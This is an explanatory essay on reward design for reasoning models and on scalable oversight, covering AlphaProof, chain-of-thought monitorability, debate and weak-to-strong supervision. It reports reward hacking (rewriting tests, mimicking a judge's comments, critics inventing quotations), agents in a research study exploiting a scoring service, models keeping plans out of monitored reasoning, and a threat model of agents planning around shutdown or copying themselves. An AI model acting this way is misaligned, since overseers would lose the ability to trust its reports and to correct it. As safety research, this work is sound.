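Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because proofs are difficult to check. AlphaProof, the closest counterpart to AlphaZero in mathematics, avoids this difficulty by writing its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in detail.

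AlphaProof's initial training relied on human work. DeepMind first trained a 3-billion-parameter network to predict text in a large collection of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. These human steps made up 10 percent of its training examples throughout reinforcement learning.

AlphaZero could generate its own games from a single starting position, but AlphaProof needed problems to work on. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translator succeeded 60 percent of the time. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could learn by trying to prove or disprove it. Lean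 can check a proof without an answer key, so it could verify proofs of statements nobody had proved before.

AlphaProof searches for a proof much as AlphaZero searches for a move, but its network estimates how many more steps the proof will need instead of who will win. Each step subtracts one point from the reward, which favours short proofs. When Lean confirms a proof, the network trains on the proof's steps, as AlphaGo Zero's network trained on the choices made by its search.

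This training seems to have improved AlphaProof in ways that extra search alone could not. Hubert and colleagues report that the final network solved about 30 percent of past olympiad problems with a search of only 300 simulations, a level that earlier versions couldn't reach even with vastly more search. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the less trained model caught up when given more attempts. AlphaProof's much longer training, its search and its huge supply of problems may each have contributed to the difference.

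For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains at test time. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on these variants and the original problem together. What it learns from the easier variants can help it solve the original.

| Computing per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Putnam undergraduate competition |
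|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time practice, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time practice, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

*The chips are Google's TPUs. The olympiad problems exclude geometry.*

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after two to three days of training on each, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

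The competition problems all had human solutions, unlike the open problems that AI systems solved in autumn 2026. AlphaProof's results therefore don't by themselves show that it surpassed the best mathematicians, but its reward would not have stopped it from doing so.

### When every attempt fails

A model can learn from an outcome reward only on problems it sometimes solves. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, each gets a reward of 0, which equals the group average, so GRPO doesn't favor any of them. If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, about 15 percent of groups will contain at least one correct answer. If it solves the problem once in ten thousand attempts, only about one group in 600 will. AlphaProof had the same difficulty because DeepMind trained it only on successful searches.

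Demonstrations can help here. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models 256 attempts at each training problem to identify those that were barely solvable or just out of reach. They fine-tuned each model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, continued with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the process twice. Across five models, pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. With reinforcement learning alone, it fell by half a point.

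This resembles the role of human build orders in AlphaStar's training. The reward is for correct answers, so it doesn't favor the teacher's approach if the model finds a better one.

A teacher can't provide solutions to problems that nobody knows how to solve. One alternative is to practice on variants of a problem, as AlphaProof does, because solving an easier one can supply the missing steps. This requires generating easier problems that are relevant, which is perhaps harder in some branches of mathematics than in others. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems at the 2024 olympiad, and even with its largest compute budget it proved only 20 percent of past olympiad problems in that subject, compared with 76 percent in number theory.

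### Tasks without a verifier

For writing and many other tasks, no program can decide whether an answer is good. Guo and colleagues say that scaling up reinforcement learning for such tasks is still an open problem. When they trained R1 to be helpful in conversation, they used a model of human preferences as the reward, but only for the last 400 steps of training, because with more steps R1 could learn to exploit that reward.

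Even where a verifier exists, it may not check everything developers care about. A program that compares final answers gives full credit to faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Yue and colleagues checked six of the hardest AIME problems that their trained model answered correctly and found a valid chain of thought for only four.

Training a model on mathematics and code may not fully avoid the problem on tasks that developers can't check, because the evidence so far suggests that the reasoning skills carry over only partly. R1-Zero did well on science questions but was weak at writing and general questions. The survey of reasoning models cites research in which reasoning learned from verifiable rewards helped much less with general questions than with checkable ones.

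*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers trained a model on equations about strings of text. The model learned to derive the answers to familiar kinds of equation, but it went back to listing possibilities on unfamiliar kinds, which worked badly. It used derivation on the unfamiliar kinds only when the researchers added a related type of equation with reversible operations to its training. If larger models behave the same way, a strategy learned from mathematics may not appear in a financial analysis unless developers can find checkable tasks similar enough to bring it out.

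## What is lost when reasoning need not look human

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in a set format, regardless of how it worded its reasoning, and people often found that reasoning hard to read. According to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. A bilingual reader might still follow that, but if a model's reasoning moves further from anything people write, developers will find it harder to tell how the model reached an answer or whether it cheated. Preventing that might be worth some loss of performance, and DeepSeek measured one such loss.

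### The cost of keeping to one language

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for language consistency:

R = words in the target language / all words,

counted over the chain of thought. If 50 words in a chain of 1,000 are in the wrong language, the score is 0.95. DeepSeek added this score directly to the other rewards, so a change of language that turns a wrong answer into a right one is still worthwhile: it gains 1 point and loses 0.05. The language score matters more when all 16 answers to a question are equally correct. If 15 are entirely in English and one is 5 percent Chinese, GRPO's formula gives that one about −3.9, as strong a signal as a lone correct answer gets.

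Guo and colleagues tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from readable worked solutions. The reward kept language consistency stable during reinforcement learning, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more. With the reward, the model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

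The reward reduced performance only slightly, at least for this model. The test also shows that a model that starts with readable solutions may not keep writing them, since this model's solutions became less readable during training until the researchers added the reward. It doesn't show how much the reward would reduce the performance of a model like R1-Zero, which never had readable solutions to start from, or a model whose best reasoning is hard to express in ordinary language.

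The language reward affects the form of the reasoning but not the strategy. A chain of thought full of thirds that ends in 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) scores as high as one that uses only whole numbers, so this reward doesn't impose the ceiling that an imitation-derived reward can. It also guarantees very little about the reasoning, since a chain of thought that repeated one English word a thousand times would get the maximum score.

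### Rewards that models learn to exploit

For open-ended requests, DeepSeek used a reward model that scored how helpful an answer was. It learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, after another DeepSeek model had compared each pair four times. The developers discarded pairs with close scores and made sure the preferred answers weren't longer overall than the rejected ones. Even so, Guo and colleagues report a training run in which the helpfulness score rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. They call it reward hacking when a model exploits its reward in this way.

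The reward model had learned only from questions that didn't require reasoning, so some of the decline may have occurred because training neglected programming rather than because the system exploited a flaw. Either way, developers who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because models tend to exploit them during large-scale training and retraining them takes substantial resources. Experiments with R-AIRL and RARO suggested that the same concern applies to imitation-derived rewards from a trained critic.

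Outcome rewards can be exploited. For example, a model that earns points when its code passes a set of tests can get a perfect score by rewriting the tests. Imitation-derived rewards can be exploited too, so choosing one doesn't remove the risk. A better argument for human-like reasoning is that people who read it might notice the exploitation, but this works only if the written reasoning at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer.

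### Whether the written reasoning affects the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with two measures. For the first, causal importance, they cut off a chain of thought after k tokens, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability p_k that it gave to the answer it would eventually have chosen. They then compared this with p_T, the probability after the full chain of T tokens:

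CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 10 percent throughout the first half of its reasoning and 90 percent after that. The causal importance of the reasoning is then about 0.18, using natural logarithms. If the probability had been 90 percent from the start, the score would be zero, because the answer was in effect settled before the model wrote anything.

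The second measure, sufficiency, uses another language model as a reader. The researchers remove the answer from the chain of thought and ask the reader to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The chain scores 1 if the reader gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. This is only a rough test of whether someone could check the reasoning, because a chain can pass with steps missing, and a good solution might fail because it was written for a reader who has the question.

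Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it for correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, the model tended to write out concrete calculations that affected its answer. When it had to rotate and crop grids of numbers, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Causal importance rose on Countdown, a number puzzle much like making 24.

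The reasoning seems to have been least informative where the model didn't need it. Yu and colleagues trained another copy to answer without reasoning. On the puzzles where both measures had ended up low, the copy that wrote out its reasoning was about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than the one that didn't. On the other puzzles, it was 18 points more accurate. This is somewhat reassuring for oversight, since written reasoning is more likely to matter on problems that a model can't solve without it.

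Expert examples made a large difference. For eight puzzles on which both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain its solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the small model on these explanations, leaving out the final answers, and then rewarded it for correct answers as before:

| Expert explanations | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
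| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

*Approximate scores at the end of reinforcement learning.*

Accuracy also rose, from about 30 percent without the explanations to between 50 and 63 percent with the larger sets. But o3-mini was much stronger than its student, so the experiment doesn't show how much such examples would hold back a model already close to its teacher's level. Also, o3-mini wrote its explanations specifically for teaching. Guo and colleagues point out that people's written solutions often leave out where they reconsidered or checked their work, so ordinary expert solutions might be less useful.

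Yu and colleagues got a similar effect without an expert by adding either measure to the reward for correct answers. Training on one measure generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could have raised its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, but scores also rose on a stricter version that removed any paraphrase of the question. Developers can therefore encourage reasoning that a reader can follow without requiring it to resemble an expert's. However, the reader in this experiment was a language model, and models trained for longer might learn other ways to exploit it. All the models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

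### Frontier models that write less down

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies and institutes, argued that when a model thinks in human language, people can read its reasoning and have a chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They warned that this opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

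OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reported that frontier models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. This was one reason for hope, because a model that can't easily keep something out of its chain of thought will find it harder to hide a plan from a monitor that reads it.

Later evidence is less encouraging. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

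One of these changes is that models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. In the institute's tests on mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. If the pattern Yu and colleagues found in small models also holds at this scale, written reasoning will become optional, and perhaps uninformative, on a growing range of problems.

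Recent models are also better at leaving out specified content when researchers tell them to, but they struggle to keep doing so when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so these results don't show how often models conceal anything in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Models also become better at solving problems without written reasoning after some design changes, and as their base models get better at predicting text. A forum post by draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), collects further evidence for this link with text prediction. OpenAI calls its two measures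 imperfect because neither directly tests whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Staying close to human data doesn't keep a model's reasoning visible, which complicates the case for human examples. A base model learns to predict text by imitating it, and much of that text comes from people. The better the model is at this imitation, the less it needs to reason in writing.

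Rewarding expert-like reasoning might not keep a model's actual reasoning visible either. The reward applies to the text, and a model could write convincing expert steps after reaching its answer in some other way. DeepSeek faced a related problem with R1. It scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, for safety. A model can earn a high safety score by having no harmful plan or by leaving a harmful plan out of the text.

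Silver and Sutton would accept a much bigger departure from human reasoning. They think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect systems that learn from experience to find more efficient ones, perhaps using continuous calculations instead of words. They acknowledge that this may make these systems harder to interpret.

### Human feedback on goals

People could still influence such a system by shaping its goals. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that combines measurements from the world according to what the user wants. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network might turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts how it combines the measurements.

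Training would therefore happen at two levels. The system would learn to increase the measured quantities, while the user's feedback would change which quantities count and by how much. Silver and Sutton hope that this will allow a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of independent learning. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton say that under their approach the reward would change when people showed concern, long before that happened. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another, and say that neither process guarantees perfect alignment.

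Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, replied within weeks in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). He agrees that future AI systems will probably learn mainly from experience, but argues that this proposal would not make them want what people want. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward also depends on the user's satisfaction, a sufficiently capable agent could pressure or manipulate the user into saying they are satisfied.

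Byrnes argues that the two-level design doesn't help. He imagines a system that sets the weights on 100 measurements in response to feedback, and calls the possible combinations "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses among them.

He also expects the way such agents plan to cause problems. They typically judge a plan with a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong about a plan unlike any they have tried. The actual reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted, which would be too late if the agent had planned to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward.

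Developers currently deal with bad rewards by watching what a system does, switching it off and changing the reward. DeepSeek did something similar when it kept R1's training on preference rewards short. It could do this because it had a separate measure of performance and R1 did nothing to stop it. Byrnes expects this approach to work for a while and then fail badly, once an agent can foresee that its developers might switch it off and plan around them. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example depends on feedback that arrives in time and stays honest, and Byrnes doubts that either condition will hold with a very capable agent.

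Byrnes's examples make a strong case against simple rewards, but they don't prove that every combination of measurements would be disastrous. He admits that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread how the two levels fit together. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes thinks that a suitable reward probably exists, though nobody has found it yet.

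Byrnes's argument also suggests that language models pick up some of people's ordinary decency along with their knowledge, because they learn to continue human text as a person would. An agent trained mainly on rewards from the world learns differently. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but that gives it no reason to respect queues. Byrnes therefore treats friendly behaviour as some evidence that today's language models are safe, but wouldn't say the same of such an agent.

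On this account, the benefit comes from training on a broad range of human behaviour, which most language models get before anyone rewards their reasoning. Rewarding a model for reasoning that resembles expert financial analyses would probably add little to that benefit, because those analyses show how experts value companies but contain very little about how experts treat people.

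## Supervising solutions that experts could not have produced

Experts often find it easier to choose the better of two attempts than to write a worked solution. With help from AI systems, they can sometimes judge work they couldn't otherwise follow, and in mathematics a computer can check a proof that nobody has read. Each of these methods lets developers reward solutions that the experts couldn't have written.

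*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares demonstrating a solution to P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and recognising one to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. According to the paper, a model that learns from demonstrations can't go beyond them except by removing unsystematic errors. Chess models, sampled at a low temperature, surpassed weak players in this way. Someone who only has to recognise a good result can also credit solutions they would never have found, as the player who keeps to whole numbers could after checking that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) equals 24.

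### Comparing attempts

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a backflip to Hopper, a simulated robot with one jointed leg, by relying on the fact that most people can recognize a backflip when they see one. A person would struggle to demonstrate the backflip, because they would have to choose the force at every joint from moment to moment, and it is unclear how to write a formula that rewards one.

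The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each moment of a clip a reward, using the formula that T-REX later applied to ranked demonstrations. The robot trained on the learned reward, and the person then compared clips of its new attempts. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a later system that taught the same robot a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes.

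No one showed the robot how to do a backflip. Early clips probably contained nothing like one, so the person could only choose the clip that came closer, and the robot learned the movements by trial and error.

Training on human choices worked better than training on the true score in Enduro, a racing game. A program that learns from the score has to pass other cars by accident before it gets any reward. The raters also rewarded progress toward passing a car, so the program could start learning earlier.

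In Q*bert, the program that learned from human choices never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. Clips are even harder to judge when a strategy pays off later. The T-REX policy earned most of its Q*bert points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, and someone who saw only two seconds of that might think the player was in trouble.

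An unfamiliar strategy can also look bad to people who see all of it. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol looked bad to professional commentators, and a reward built from their first impressions would have trained the program not to play it.

Familiarity can outweigh quality even when raters know which answers are correct. Suppose they compare two attempts at each problem, one using method A, which is right 60 percent of the time, and one using method B, which is right 90 percent. They always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. When both are right or both are wrong, they choose the method they know, A, 80 percent of the time. If the two methods succeed independently of each other, only B is right on 36 percent of problems, only A is right on 6 percent, and the other 58 percent are ties. The raters therefore choose A in about 52 percent of comparisons, and a reward model given only the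 method used in each attempt would favour A. It would favour B only if the raters chose A in fewer than about 76 percent of ties.

A reward model that learned to recognise correct answers could avoid this problem. But in nearly every comparison of financial analyses, raters can't tell which one is correct, because they don't yet know which forecast will come true.

### Amplifying a person's judgement

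AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict what its own search would choose, and the search improved as the network did. Paul Christiano treats this as a general method in his October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Search amplifies the network, because consulting it many times produces better moves than consulting it once. Training then teaches the network to find those moves without the search. Christiano proposed doing the same with human judgement, by finding a way to make a model smarter by letting it think for longer, without changing what it is trying to do.

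Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, replace the search with a person. The person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines their answers into a final one. The model then learns to give that final answer directly.

At the start, the model's answers are random and don't help the person, so the model learns to answer only questions the person can answer alone. Once it can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns to answer those too. To save human time, another model learns to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers.

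This is still imitation, and a perfect learner would only match the person working with the current copies. But that team gets better with each round, as AlphaGo Zero's search did, so the model's target keeps rising. The model also learns only from the final answers, so it doesn't have to divide the question the way the person did and may find a quicker way to answer the whole question.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model was given a shuffle of 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after the shuffle was repeated up to 64 times. A person could divide this question by asking where the item is after half the shuffles, and then where the remaining half would take it. The model learned all five tasks in modestly more training steps than a model trained on the right answers, although each question took about twice as much computation.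 It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide questions, while the model trained on right answers needed tens of millions of those answers.

However, a hand-written program played the part of the person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can divide real problems in this way. That question is still open, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which notes that some tasks don't divide cleanly and that helpers can make mistakes when their part is vague or has lost its context. For example, an analyst who asks separately about a company's sales, costs and debts might miss a problem that shows up only when all three are viewed together.

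The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is weakest on how errors are detected. Every game of Go has a winner, however badly it is played, so mistakes in the network's judgement eventually show up in the results. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that amplified human judgement has no such signal. Christiano accepted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the experiments.

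Without a final result to check against, small mistakes can build up. Suppose a person splits a question in two, splits each of those in two, and continues for six levels, then combines the answers correctly 99 percent of the time. The full answer depends on 63 combinations, so if any mistake spoils it, it will be right only about 53 percent of the time. People could catch some of these mistakes by asking the same question in different ways, but not if they made the same mistake each time.

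Alex Mennen (2018) makes a separate objection in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*. He argues that the comparison hides the difference between being capable and trying to do what people want, because people measure a Go program only by how well it plays. Christiano partly anticipates this in his post. He says that using AlphaGo Zero's kind of search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned with people's wishes, and he hopes that other forms of amplification will.

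### Debate

In debate, the person doesn't have to divide the question, because two AI systems look for the part that matters. Irving and colleagues also begin with Go. If AlphaZero recommends a move, only a player of similar strength can tell whether it is the best one. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with a countermove, and the two can play on until the game ends and a novice can count the score. The novice sees only one of an enormous number of possible games, but if both players are strong, that game is good evidence about the move.

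Two AI systems can debate a factual question. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. Counting them all would be tedious for a judge, so Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob points to the half where her count is wrong. Alice then divides that half, Bob points again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. To catch the false claim about the whole range, the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that one number is prime.

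Debate could in theory settle any question in PSPACE, given perfect play and enough rounds. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and is probably much larger. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, and say that debate's usefulness depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

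The prime-number example satisfies this claim because Bob can count the primes and the judge can check the last one. Real arguments may not allow either check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but hard for a judge to evaluate. In a long financial argument, Bob might be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the faulty step. When the argument ends, the judge has to rely on their own opinion, whereas in Go the rules determine the score.

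Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two competing programs chose the pixels. But neither program could fake a pixel, and the researchers stress that debate needs this kind of reliable evidence.

### Debates with people and models as judges

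Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people who were not experts in the subject. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the wider topic.

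The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate. Hearing from a single AI adviser that argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned did not help, as accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Accuracy rose most, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, in groups whose members voted with different weights.

This is encouraging, but 57.6 percent isn't far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but chance could easily have produced that difference.

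As a judge, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent accuracy after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent. In discussions among similar AI judges, those in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than those in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. This is some evidence that lies aren't always easier to refute, although the pattern reversed among more varied judges.

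Elasky and colleagues tested debate by having a strong model answer programming and logic problems, then having the same model act as a critic and agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Compared with letting the strong model argue unopposed, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said instead of just repeating it.

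In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This helps training because the policy learns to produce more answers like the ones the judge accepts, including the wrong ones. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. With only five pairs, though, the two conditions are still just a promising hypothesis.

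### Training on a judge's verdicts

Those experiments tested judges without training the models they judged. Judging is harder during training, because the model can learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The judge read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of readings in which it accepted the answer. In the debate version, a second copy of the model being trained criticised the solution before the judge saw it, and received whatever share of the reward the solution lost.

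| Model and reward | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Policy rewarded by the judge alone | 72.6% |
| Policy rewarded by the judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Policy rewarded for matching the right answer | 77.3% |

*The last three figures are the highest accuracy reached during training.*

The policy started slightly below the judge and rose well above it at its peak, even without a critic. Training on the judge's verdicts had taught the model to solve problems that the judge often couldn't. Under ideal conditions, a policy trained with a reward derived from imitating the judge's own solutions would have stopped at 66.7 percent.

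Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to exploit the judge. It added comments to its solutions that looked like the judge's own. It did this about 90 percent of the time when training was 30 percent complete, and almost always by 60 percent. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability probably matters more than the extra two points, because developers can't measure accuracy on the tasks that need debate most and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

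The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the policy of misreading the question. Letting the policy reply to the critique compensated for much of the judge's weakness.

Some simpler methods failed, including showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better. The policy exploited the judge even faster than before, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. Comparing two answers had helped RARO, but RARO kept retraining its critic, while this judge stayed fixed.

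### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A supervisor who often makes mistakes can still be useful if the learner picks up what the supervisor is getting at without copying the mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small model standing in for people and a large one for a future system that knows more than they do. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers train the small model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also train a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. The result is the performance gap recovered:

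PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the copy trained on correct labels 90, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that reproduced its supervisor's labels perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

A student can do better than 0 because it already knows much from its earlier training. If the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, learning the task may be easier than learning each mistake. Burns and colleagues encouraged this by adding a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. But if the supervisor makes the same kind of mistake every time, the student can learn it as part of the task, as with the consistently mistaken demonstrator.

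Later work found that the effect is fragile. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested it on images that had been blurred or otherwise degraded, so the supervisor was labeling a different kind of image from those it had learned on. In 11 of 19 cases the student did worse than its supervisor, which gives a negative PGR. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when supervisor and student are closer in size, which is a bad sign for people who have to supervise systems much more capable than themselves.

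Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat comparisons and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, for about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming.

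One method in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which reached 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each example. It relies more on the student's predictions where the supervisor seems unreliable. This makes sense when the student is more accurate, but the supervisor then has less influence on the final behaviour.

The Claude agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service that returned the PGR, which depends on the correct labels. They therefore used correct labels to choose a training method, even though the student never trained on them, so the 0.97 doesn't show that a weak supervisor is nearly as good as correct labels. Someone supervising a system that knows more than any person wouldn't have such a service.

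The success also did not carry over to a larger model. When Wen and colleagues tried the 0.78 method on Claude Sonnet 4, performance improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they failed to bring out what the model knew.

Some agents also bypassed the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer without using the supervisor. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result. Anthropic warns that future systems could produce an "alien science" whose ideas are much harder for people to verify, in which case research on supervision would also need to be supervised.

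### Formal proofs

A proof checker can verify a valid proof even if experts would find the argument unfamiliar or unpersuasive. AlphaProof was trained using this kind of check, and in autumn 2026 AI systems used such checks to settle famous open problems that no expert could have shown them how to solve.

On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and the computer check of the proof doesn't depend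 on who had the idea.

On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem. An operator transforms the points of a space, and the problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed part of that space into itself. An internal Claude model found a counterexample, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

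These results show that people can accept work that goes beyond every existing demonstration, but not which training reward made that work possible. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human mathematics before any reinforcement learning, and developers often combine several rewards afterwards. To find out how much each reward contributed, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards and give them the same open problems.

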